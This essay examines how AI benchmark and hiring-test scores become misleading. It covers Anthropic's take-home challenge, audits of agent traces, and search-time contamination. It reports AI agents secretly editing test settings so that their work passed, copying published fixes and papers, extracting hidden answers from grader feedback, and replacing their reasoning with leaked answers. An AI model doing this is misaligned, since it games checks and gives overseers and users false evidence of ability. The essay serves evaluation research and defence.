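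For the second attempt, Hume looked for something much stranger and took the idea from Zachtronics, which makes puzzle games about programming. In its game *Shenzhen I/O*, the player spreads a program over several chips, each of which holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers. Good players therefore find other places to keep information. For example, a program can continue from a different line depending on which of two things happened, so that its position in the code records which one it was.

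The third version of the take-home is a series of such puzzles, in which candidates use a tiny instruction set and try to write programs with as few instructions as possible. Hume wrote one medium-hard puzzle and gave it to Opus 4.5, which failed. He then added more puzzles and had colleagues confirm that people who knew them less well could still beat Claude. The unfamiliar rules are meant to keep the model from benefiting from its greater experience.

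Candidates get a program that checks whether a solution is valid, but no debugging tools. They can add a few print statements or have an AI model build an interactive debugger in minutes, and part of the test is choosing sensibly between these options. Having many separate puzzles may also make scores depend less on luck. Hume wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have", and was sorry to lose the original's resemblance to real work.

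Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of the team's most capable engineers beat every candidate so far. The engineer's result is reassuring but concerns one person. The correlation is slightly awkward evidence, because the original test was most valuable for finding people whose past work didn't yet show how good they were, and a test that only agreed with the résumé would miss them. Hume doesn't give the number of candidates or the size of the correlation, and nobody could have known in the first months how the new hires would turn out.

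### The public challenge

In January 2026, Anthropic released a version with the second version's chip, the original version's slow starter code, and no time limit. Anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result when it launched, could send their code to Anthropic's recruiters.

On the first day, people submitted several solutions below 1,300 cycles, but Anthropic found that none was valid. In each case, an AI model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. For example, a model can find code for multiple cores in the simulator, write a program that uses them, see no improvement, and "fix" the setting that limits the chip to one core. The person submitting the result may not know that the model changed the setting. Anthropic now asks entrants to confirm that the test files are unchanged.

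Honest entries soon passed the threshold. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes how someone who at first understood nothing of the problem used AI as a kind of teacher and reached 1,474 cycles, just good enough to write to the recruiters. An outsider's account, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, reported 1,218 cycles on 9 February 2026, well below Opus 4.5's best.

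That outsider's progress shows how much there was to find beyond the memory trick. The first working program, without the trick, took 2,107 cycles. Keeping the top levels of the tree in the scratchpad and changing the order of the work reduced that to 1,548. The largest later gain, from 1,498 to 1,240, came from splitting up vector operations to fill idle slots meant for single numbers. A small compiler did the packing. The write-up gives neither the hours spent nor whether an AI model helped, so the result isn't clean evidence of what people can do by themselves.

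It also estimates that the arithmetic alone needs about 1,092 cycles, assuming 16 operations per step. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, written two weeks after the release, says that the cycle count can go below 1,000 if the programmer removes some operations and balances the rest almost perfectly across the slots in every cycle. The post calls the task an "OK proxy" for work on compilers. It lists features the simulated chip lacks, such as instructions that take longer than one cycle, and prefers the challenge without a time limit.

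By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 999 cycles, 27% below Opus 4.5's best and 18% below the outsider's score from February. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists the run, in which the model worked at maximum effort for four hours from a single request. It also lists 1,378 cycles for Claude Opus 4.8 after three hours, and 1,404 for GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after 48 hours of repeated attempts. Paradigm, an investment firm, hosts the public leaderboard for the challenge. The leaderboard began as a community project and has no connection with Anthropic. Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce.

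The leaderboard measures something different from the hiring test. Entrants have no two-hour limit, can submit repeatedly, and keep only their best result. Paradigm runs each program on nine fresh sets of random numbers and counts the worst result, so an entrant can't win with a lucky set. It also simulates the chip with its own code, which prevents the tampering that spoiled the first day. Paradigm's *API*, the documentation for submitting by program, says the system is designed to let an AI agent compete on a person's behalf, so a person's name at the top of the ranking doesn't show that a person wrote the winning program.

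### Do people still win with unlimited time?

Hume claimed in January that human experts keep an advantage when they have enough time. That claim rests on the best human score, which Anthropic has never published. The notes with the released code describe it only as "substantially" below 1,363 cycles. If the record is 1,100 cycles, Fable 5 has beaten it in an afternoon. If it is 950, the record still stands, though probably not by a substantial margin. A record below 1,000 is plausible, because scores that low were already known to be possible in February.

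Anthropic also allowed candidates to use AI, so the comparison was never between people alone and models alone. The record may belong to someone who used AI. If so, it shows that a person could add something to the models of that time, which is what an employer wants to know, but not how much that person would add to Fable 5.

The public challenge is no longer much use for finding engineers, whoever holds the record. A score of 1,487 was impressive in January. By March, GPT-5.4 could beat it with almost no human help, and the score quickly fell to 1,280 after the experimenter passed the program to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had warned that new models might change which scores it found impressive.

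Hume ended the post by wondering how long the third version would last, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have reported since then whether newer models can solve its puzzles. The models' gains on the old task are weak evidence of whether they can, because Hume chose the puzzles to be unlike it. But Anthropic cleared the new test for use after checking it with Opus 4.5, and has since released several stronger models.

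The work has kept changing too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. One of them, Rieseberg, has dropped coding interviews. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and employees couldn't keep up with reading what the agents produced. The third version of the take-home calls for judgement mainly when a candidate decides how much debugging tooling to build, and the rest of the score still depends on writing a very short program.

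## When using a tool is a shortcut and when it is the skill being tested

A candidate taking Anthropic's third take-home can have an AI model build a debugger. Deciding whether to do so is part of the skill being tested, and a score earned with the debugger still measures what Anthropic wants to measure. In the public challenge, AI models improved some entrants' scores by changing the test files, which made those scores worthless.

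Using a tool is a shortcut when it lets an agent earn the score without the ability the test is meant to measure, even if the rules allow the tool. An agent can also break a rule without taking a shortcut. Shao and colleagues record a rule violation when an agent edits a file outside the permitted area, but they question the score only if undoing the edit would lower it.

### Whether the score needed the ability

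*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The clearest violation it describes is in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent is supposed to work this out and refuse. An agent that always returned an empty response, without using search or code, passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

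Shao and colleagues apply the "only if" half of this condition to the whole protocol, which they write as

$$\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\}$$

$E$ is the environment, meaning the files, tools and programs the agent can use. $I$ is the information the agent receives, including any feedback on its attempts. $S$ is the scoring function, which gives credit, and $V$ is verification, the evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. In a school exam, the mark scheme corresponds to $S$ and the invigilator to $V$, because supervision makes it reasonable to believe that the marks reflect what the student knows.

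Web access changed what the questions in one science benchmark measured. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of science problems from OpenAI, some based on the problem writers' own research. The team asked for original problems and tested the models without web browsing, and GPT-5.2 solved 25% of the research problems. Shao and colleagues examined runs in which agents could search, and found that many had located the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

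Another of their cases comes from a software repair benchmark built from changes programmers had made to public projects. The task's identifier contained the reference number of the original change. The agent downloaded the project's public history, found the published repair and submitted the same files. The benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could work out a repair itself, but its score reflected its ability to find an existing one.

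A third case is open to dispute. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps that puts any input in order, and the agent had to produce a short one for 16 inputs. It got full marks by submitting the best known network, a publicly documented design with 60 comparisons. Nothing in the record suggested that it had searched for a network itself. Shao and colleagues call this a shortcut because they think the task was meant to test search. The task comes from a benchmark that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *AutoLab*, and the benchmark's own description says the task can be done by careful search or by reproducing a published design. If reproducing the design was acceptable, the score misleads only people who take it as evidence of search. Evaluators therefore have to say what a score is supposed to measure before anyone can decide whether a method of earning it is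 a shortcut.

### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

A score can still be valid when the answer was within the agent's reach. Shao and colleagues describe how a score becomes misleading in three steps, which they call expose, exploit and mislead. The protocol exposes an answer or some control over the scoring, the agent uses it, and people mistake the resulting credit for evidence of the ability being tested.

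A shortcut doesn't invalidate a score if the agent doesn't take it. In one AutoLab task, an agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data, and the correct results were in a folder it could read. The agent didn't use them and wrote a real program, so its score is sound, though another agent's might not be. A score can also be meaningless when the agent has exploited nothing. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the summary it had been asked for, and received full marks for an empty file.

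To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues use the gap

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. Suppose an agent repairs 14 of 20 programs, a score of 0.70. The evaluators then block the projects' public histories, change nothing else, and run the agent again. It repairs nine, a score of 0.45, so $G$ is 0.25.

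The second run must remove only the shortcut. If the evaluators had disconnected the agent from the internet, it would also have lost the programming documentation and might have repaired only seven programs. The measured gap would then have been 0.35, but 0.10 of that would have come from losing legitimate help.

Shao and colleagues report five gaps, from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest comes from the empty summary. In another case, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, and the software that generated the data always listed causes before effects. Relying on that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. A gap of 0.835 comes from an agent that submitted more than 400 attempts and used the error reported after each one to reconstruct the hidden answers.

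These figures are examples of how bad a shortcut can be and don't measure the typical effect. Shao and colleagues built the case with the ordered variables as a demonstration, and two of the gaps come from problems that another team found while building its own benchmark. The smallest gap, 0.447, is for FrontierScience, where runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Runs that didn't match a paper may also have been worse in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole gap.

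### The audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks to find out how common such failures are. A trace, also called a transcript, is the record of what an agent did in one run. Their method, HackDetect, first filters each trace for events worth checking, such as opening a file that should be hidden. An AI judge, by default GPT-5.5, then examines the events one at a time and decides whether the protocol exposed something, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. The judge must cite specific lines in the records, and software checks that those lines exist.

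The audit examined 494 passing runs from 960 FrontierScience attempts. It found a problem in 331 of those passing runs, or 67.0%, mostly copying from source papers. The rates were similar for the two models tested, at 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6.

The judge probably missed some copying. People had labelled 53 of these traces and found copying in 38. The judge flagged 29 of those 38, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs that had worked out the answer. If its error rates were the same across all the runs, the true share of copying would be above 80%, but 53 traces are too few to make that correction reliable. GPT-5.5 also judged some of its own runs, at least under the default settings.

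For AutoLab, the audit reports that 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%) had a shortcut available, whether or not the agent took it, so this figure isn't comparable to the earlier percentage. In several of these tasks, including the one with the two tables, the agent did the work properly. The paper's summary describes both percentages as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", which is too strong for AutoLab.

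The AutoLab result is still a warning to designers, because Xu and colleagues took more care than most. They kept the final test data away from the agent, gave a zero for changing protected files, and had another AI agent look for shortcuts while they built the tasks. Even so, the audit found a task in which the agent's own program could read the correct answers during scoring. Eleven of the 24 exposed tasks had weaknesses in how they were scored. For example, some timed a program repeatedly on identical data, so the program could store its first answer and return it instantly on later runs.

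The rate was 21.7% or lower on every other benchmark. Five of those rates come from traces that Shao and colleagues picked because they looked suspicious, so random samples would probably have given lower rates. Five sets of traces had no problems, but four of those came from internal test suites, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Automatic scanners for transcripts

In the same month, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) published similar work in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners, based on Zhu and colleagues' checklist, that look for answers the agent could access or guess, broken tools, and unclear instructions about answer format. The last two usually make scores too low. For example, one benchmark marked "light blue" wrong because the expected colour of a line in a chart was "blue".

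The scanners found problems in well-known benchmarks. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code from published studies and report the results. In one task, the agent had to run an analysis and read two labels off the final chart. It found the labels in the script that draws the chart and skipped the analysis. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official repair in the project's history and copied it, including the explanatory comments. Shao and colleagues' agent had also submitted a published repair, on a different benchmark and with a different model, so that case was not an isolated accident.

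Mohl and colleagues then compared the scanners with human graders. When GPT-5.4 scanned for reachable answers, it caught about 70% of the cases that the graders confirmed, but only 39% of the cases it flagged were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%, and 62% of the cases it flagged were correct. Both did badly at spotting broken tools. The graders could see the scanners' output while they worked on the final test set, so these results may overstate how well the scanners and graders agree.

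The scanners raised many false alarms because they did not account for what the test required. They flagged almost every run on a cybersecurity benchmark for reaching forbidden information, although finding such information was the task. A person therefore has to check the alarms.

A clean scan is informative only if it covers enough runs. Suppose that 5% of runs contain a flaw and the scanner catches half of them. It will then correctly flag 2.5% of runs, and the chance that it finds nothing in 120 runs is

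$$0.975^{120} \approx 0.05$$

If a scanner finds no flaws in about 120 runs, that is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw rate of 5% or more. With human graders who catch 80% of flaws, about 75 runs are enough. Either result applies only to the model that produced the runs, since a stronger one may find a shortcut that the first never tried. A scanner also can't detect a fault in the scoring program unless the fault leaves some sign in the transcript.

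Some designers now build in checks against gaming from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark whose designers closed shortcuts they found in pilot runs. A separate agent computes the final scores on data that the tested agent can't reach, and an AI auditor reads every run for signs of gaming.

### Contamination, saturation and reward hacking

People often use these three terms for any benchmark score they distrust, but the problems differ and so do the remedies.

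Training-data contamination happens before the test begins, when a model learns from text that contains the questions or answers. Removing the agent's tools does not prevent it, and the transcript contains no search that would reveal it. In three of the 53 hand-labelled FrontierScience traces, the model gave a memorised answer without using any tool, and Shao and colleagues treated these as outside their audit's scope. A memorised answer is also a shortcut if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but it is harder to classify if the test is meant to measure expertise. In a cybersecurity task, Claude Opus 4.6 apparently remembered a secret key written into a web program's code and used it to break in. Both scanners and the human grader were unsure whether this was a flaw, which is reasonable because such knowledge is part of a human attacker's skill.

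Saturation describes how scores are spread, regardless of how the models got them. Wang and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a set of science questions written to be hard to answer with Google. GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. GPQA now has little room to separate the best models, but we can't tell from the two scores alone whether the models used knowledge or leaked answers. A benchmark with many shortcuts may also be far from saturated, because only some agents find them.

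Reward hacking usually means that an AI system raises its score without doing what the designers wanted, for instance by altering the program that grades it. The term describes behaviour, but bad behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a misleading score. The agent that submitted an empty summary got a misleading score without trying to cheat. Mohl and colleagues found the opposite case, in which a model was given a task whose answer was a single digit and wrote a script that always printed the same digit. The script had a one in ten chance of passing and failed, so the model's score was accurate even though it had tried to cheat.

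### Calculators, documentation and AI assistants

Schools have long faced the same question when they decide which aids to give students with disabilities. In *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, Lovett (2025) distinguishes target skills, which the test is designed to measure, from access skills, which a student needs to take the test. An aid should make up for missing access skills without substituting for target skills. For example, a student who can't see well may have someone read a history exam aloud, because the exam is designed to measure knowledge of history and the student needs sight only to read the questions.

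By this standard, a calculator is a shortcut in an arithmetic test. O'Riordan and Domaleski (2020), in *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use of Test Accommodations*, say that allowing one in a test of computational skill changes what the test measures. In a physics exam, a calculator can improve the measurement because students no longer lose marks for slips in long division. Many tests mix both kinds of question. A review from NAGB, the board that oversees the main national school tests in the United States, reports that calculators helped on some questions and hindered on others. It suggests dividing tests into sections by skill so that testers can decide which aids to allow in each section.

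Looking things up during a coding test is harder to classify, because a search can return very different kinds of help. A programmer who checks the order of a function's arguments still has to design the program. For most jobs, remembering that order is an access skill, meaning one the task requires but the test isn't meant to measure, so a test that forbids looking it up partly measures memory. But if the task is to write a standard algorithm and the documentation contains a complete example, the candidate can copy it without understanding it. The designer therefore has to check what a search for each question returns, rather than allow or ban documentation as a whole.

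An AI assistant in a hiring test can, within a minute, give help that bypasses the skill being tested or help that is part of it, so the employer has to be especially clear about what the score should show. If it should show how well candidates program by themselves, an assistant that writes the program is a shortcut. If it should show how well they work with AI, using the assistant is part of the skill until candidates can pass by handing it the whole task. It then becomes a shortcut, because passing takes no skill at directing it.

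According to Lovett, if an aid meant for students with a disability also raises the scores of students without that disability, the tester should reconsider whether the aid is doing part of the task being tested. This check also applies well to AI assistants, which help nearly everyone. Before treating an AI assistant as a mere convenience, like a good keyboard, an employer should measure what the assistant can do alone.

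### When only the result matters

Some people will object that it shouldn't matter how the test taker got the result. Employers pay for working software, and a programmer who reuses a published fix saves everyone time.

Allowing tools is right when the evaluator wants the result itself. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) sets AI models problems in theoretical science whose final answers are unknown, so there is no published solution to copy. A correct answer would be valuable however the model reached it, as long as the checking is sound.

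Most tests use tasks that someone has already solved. The software project in Shao and colleagues' example already had its repair, so the agent's score was useful only as a forecast of how it would do on other faults, including those that nobody has repaired yet. Lovett makes the same point about exam aids, which can stop scores from predicting performance in situations where the aid isn't available. In the example of the 20 programs, someone who needs an agent for new faults should expect it to repair about 45% of them, not 70%.

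The objection is still partly valid if the future work will resemble the test. A company that mostly deals with faults others have already fixed should care about the 70%, and should not choose an agent that refuses to look up existing fixes. In the FrontierScience runs, both models usually passed once they had found the source paper, so the scores partly measured persistence in searching. That persistence is useful, and a test explicitly designed to measure it could keep the same questions and allow web access.

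## Questions that can be answered by searching

The damage web access does to a test depends on what the agent finds. Suppose a chemist writes a question based on an experiment from one of their own papers. An agent that finds a textbook page on that kind of reaction would still have most of the work to do. But it might find the paper itself, with the answer in the results section, or a copy of the test that includes the answer.

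Few evaluators object if a search turns up a textbook page. Whether finding the relevant paper counts as a shortcut depends, as with FrontierScience, on what the test is meant to measure. Finding a copy of the test with its answers makes the result invalid whatever the test is meant to measure, because there is no answer key to find in real work.

### "Google-proof" questions

Early designers tried to write questions that a search engine couldn't help with. The best-known result is GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions whose full name includes "Google-proof". According to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, people with PhDs scored about 65% on questions in their own field in GPQA Diamond, the most widely used subset of GPQA, and experts from other fields scored 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%.

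The top score by an AI model on GPQA Diamond had risen to 95.45% by 1 September 2026, according to the *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. Epoch AI found that the GPQA scores AI developers report mostly match its own runs, so exaggeration by developers doesn't explain the rise.

GPQA was designed to be hard for people who had a search engine but no training in the field. When researchers turned off web search in a 2025 experiment, agents' GPQA scores hardly changed. Current models have learned a great deal of graduate science and can answer without looking anything up. Some may also have seen the questions in training.

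Harder questions now stay difficult for AI for less time than they used to. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be very hard for AI, but the best models' scores on it rose by 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### Copies of the test on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) published the first formal study of search-time contamination, *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three Perplexity agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They chose Perplexity, a search company, because its software let them block particular sites and filter pages by date.

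Han and colleagues recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of the pages was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and had the benchmark's name in its address. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 3.4% of questions were contaminated for each of the three agents. The rates were 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. In one case, Sonar Deep Research had worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and submitted that instead.

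On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was more than 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the same questions again. Accuracy fell by roughly 15%. This is much better evidence that the copies on Hugging Face were helping, because the questions were identical in both runs.

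When the full benchmarks were run with search on, Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as it did without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered the agents' scores far less than turning off search did, so most of the benefit of searching came from other sites, which could have supplied legitimate information, leaked answers, or both.

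To separate these, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. The agents still did much better than without search, so the older pages contained plenty of useful material. But they scored lower than with unrestricted search on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, so newer pages had evidently been helping. The drop was clearest for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the newer pages were probably copies or discussions of the test, but the filter may also have removed ordinary new research. It also relies on the date recorded for each page and can let undated pages through. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of contamination.

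For these agents, 3.4% is probably an underestimate, because the check missed answers on blogs, in papers, and on any page without the benchmark's name in its address. The figure may not apply to other agents. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

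### Leaked answers in medical exams

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined both the addresses and the contents of pages, and distinguished three kinds of leak. In metadata leakage, the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or a site that hosts exam questions. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that has the question's wording or the passage it is based on, but no answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page has both the question and the answer.

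An AI judge decided whether a page gave away the answer. On one benchmark with hand-labelled leaks, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba that keeps a full record of its searches. The table shows the agent's results on six sets of medical questions and the share of questions for which it opened a page containing the answer.

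| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

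MedMCQA does so badly because it is older and its questions come from medical exams, which circulate on student revision sites and forums. In one example, the agent dropped its own reasoning after finding the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. A lecturer who reuses old exam questions for coursework has the same problem, whether students search for the answers themselves or have an AI model do it.

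Search raised accuracy on MedXpertQA by 12 points, although the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Most of the gain must have come from other search results, presumably medical information that a doctor might also look up.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure comes from the medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam and matches the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions without metadata leakage (20.8%). This is weak evidence, because the agent got 21 of 72 questions right with metadata leakage and 16 of 77 without, a difference that could easily be chance. It found the actual answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to its overall accuracy.

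The 4% figure is not an upper limit either. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered 95% of the questions whose answers it had found and 84% of those with only metadata leakage. The leaked answers added about 2.5 points to its score if it would otherwise have got 84% of those questions right too, and more if those questions were harder than average.

Commercial agents retrieve leaked answers too. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. Another commercial agent, Valyu, did so for none, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But Valyu did so for 78% of questions on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, so limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't prevent this if the questions came from those sources.

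### Why small gains still damage trust

Gemini Deep Research found answers to 60% of the MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. It hardly needed the leaks. The amount by which leaks inflate a score is

$$\Delta = p\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

where $p$ is the share of questions on which the agent finds a leak, $a_{\text{leak}}$ is its accuracy on them, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ is its accuracy on the same questions with the leaks blocked. For Han and colleagues' agents on Humanity's Last Exam, $p$ is about 3.4%. If the fall of 15% is in percentage points, the inflation is only about half a point. It becomes large only when an agent often finds leaks to questions that it would otherwise get wrong.

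This can happen on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions designed to test web search. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the BrowseComp question writers started from a known fact and added clues until only that fact fitted all of them. They made sure that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that the best AI models of the time failed. They made a question harder if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. BrowseComp is meant to test whether the source of a question can be found, so a search spoils the test only if it turns up the benchmark's own answers.

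In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues measured this in October 2026. They counted a run as leaked if the agent had sought out benchmark-related pages and an AI judge confirmed that the content closely matched the question. They then compared scores with and without a set of defences.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Fall on those runs, in points | Fall overall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 45.1 | 5.1 |
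| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 26.9 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 4.8 | 0.1 |

Scores are inflated by different amounts for different agents, and the inflation can be larger than the gaps used to rank them. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. In Pang and colleagues' results, Agents-A1 scored 63.4% before the defences, ahead of their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, at 61.6%. With the defences on, Agents-A1 scored 58.3% and fell behind. Pang and colleagues have an obvious interest in that result, and the five agents in the table stayed in the same order among themselves.

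The size of the error is also unknown until someone has read through the runs, and reviewers miss things. Anthropic repeatedly corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after publication. In February, an improved check found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. In March, it lowered the model's best BrowseComp score for a single agent from 83.97% to 83.73%, again because of three cases. Anthropic has also found that a model could recognise a web benchmark and obtain its answers.

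In a multi-agent BrowseComp run, the new check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly a full point. Anthropic reports that when it did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model got five of 11 flagged questions right on the rerun. An agent that finds a leaked answer might have answered correctly without it, so rerunning the question gives a fairer score than marking it wrong.

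### Blocklists

The simplest remedy is to stop the agent from opening pages that might contain the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked any web address containing one of 27 pieces of text. This blocked all of Hugging Face, the exam's own website, and study sites such as Course Hero. It also blocked a single post on X, a thread on the forum Hacker News, and two articles on Medium, which suggests that Anthropic added pages one at a time as it discovered them. A copy at a new address would get through until someone noticed it, so Anthropic also checked the transcripts.

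The defences in *Glasseek* go further by filtering the agent's search queries as well as the results, so the agent can't look up a benchmark by name, and by stopping it from reading answer files on the computer where the test runs. Accuracy on leaked runs falls with these defences in place, which shows that they remove something useful to the agents. Since they also block code repositories on GitHub, some of what they remove may be legitimate help, and the inflation may be a little smaller than the table suggests.

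A blocklist blocks only the routes to an answer that its writers have thought of. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave a web search tool to an agent that solves security puzzles. In one run, the agent installed a software package that the benchmark's makers distribute for running it, and read the answer from the package. A list of forbidden web pages might not have stopped this.

### Gated and private answers

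Many benchmark makers ask people to register before they can download the questions and answers. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both had this protection on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues' agents still found the answers because other users had downloaded the data and uploaded copies that anyone could read. Some had also removed the canary string, an unusual piece of text that benchmark makers include so that AI developers can recognise the data and keep it out of training. Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies to be taken down or gated, but a single new public copy would expose the answers again.

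Wang and colleagues recommend combining gates with agreements that forbid redistribution. An agreement might discourage researchers from posting copies, but it doesn't affect copies already online.

Keeping the answers entirely private works better against leaks of the test itself. The evaluator stores the answers and scores the submissions, so there is no official answer file to copy. But private answers don't help if the question came from a public paper, as in FrontierScience. The questions also leave the evaluator's control during testing, when an agent types parts of them into a commercial search engine. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread them further. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key for mistakes.

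### A fixed document collection

Evaluators can instead replace the web with a collection of documents they have chosen. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and replacing inadequate ones. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues added pages that turned up in searches for parts of each question but didn't answer it. The final benchmark has 100,195 documents and 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

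Every agent now searches the same documents, and the evaluator chooses the search engine. This choice had a large effect on scores. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a search engine that uses an AI model to match documents by meaning. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 15.5% to 36.1% with the same change. On the open web, companies test their agents with different search engines, so part of the gap between two published scores may come from the search engines rather than the agents.

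A fixed collection can't stop a model from answering from memory. Without any documents, GPT-5 got 26.2% of the questions right and o3 got 19.5%, while most of the other models got less than 5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models may have trained on BrowseComp. The models may also just know more. The collection has other weaknesses. It may favour models that search like o3, which proposed the first set of pages. 436 questions were dropped, many because neither o3 nor the students could find enough evidence. The collection is also less realistic than the web because it has no interactive pages or video.

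Because the researchers know which documents support each answer, they can also remove those documents. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed every supporting document from the collection and had six models search the rest. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. That fell to 6.2% when they searched the collection without the supporting documents.

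Fan and colleagues argue that the models had been guessing answers from memory and using search mainly to confirm them. The search records support this, since more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a document. The fall is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues had picked the remaining documents to be misleading, and a careful researcher might also abandon a correct guess after finding no support for it.

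### Questions about recent facts

A model can't have memorised something that happened after its training ended. Fan and colleagues used this fact to build LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions in the style of BrowseComp. Each question depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the set. They took the facts from databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software security flaws, and left out famous events because models might pick those up from later training.

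The writers then had to make the questions hard. Three people tried each one, and it was dropped if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Other checkers looked for older pages that would make the recent ones unnecessary. Finally, a separate group tried both benchmarks and solved 30% of BrowseComp's questions and 31% of the new benchmark's.

Without search, every model scored below 2%, so the questions did remove the benefit of memory. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its reported results range from 13.8 to 35.8 points. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 coming last of the 11 on BrowseComp but second among the seven open models on the new questions.

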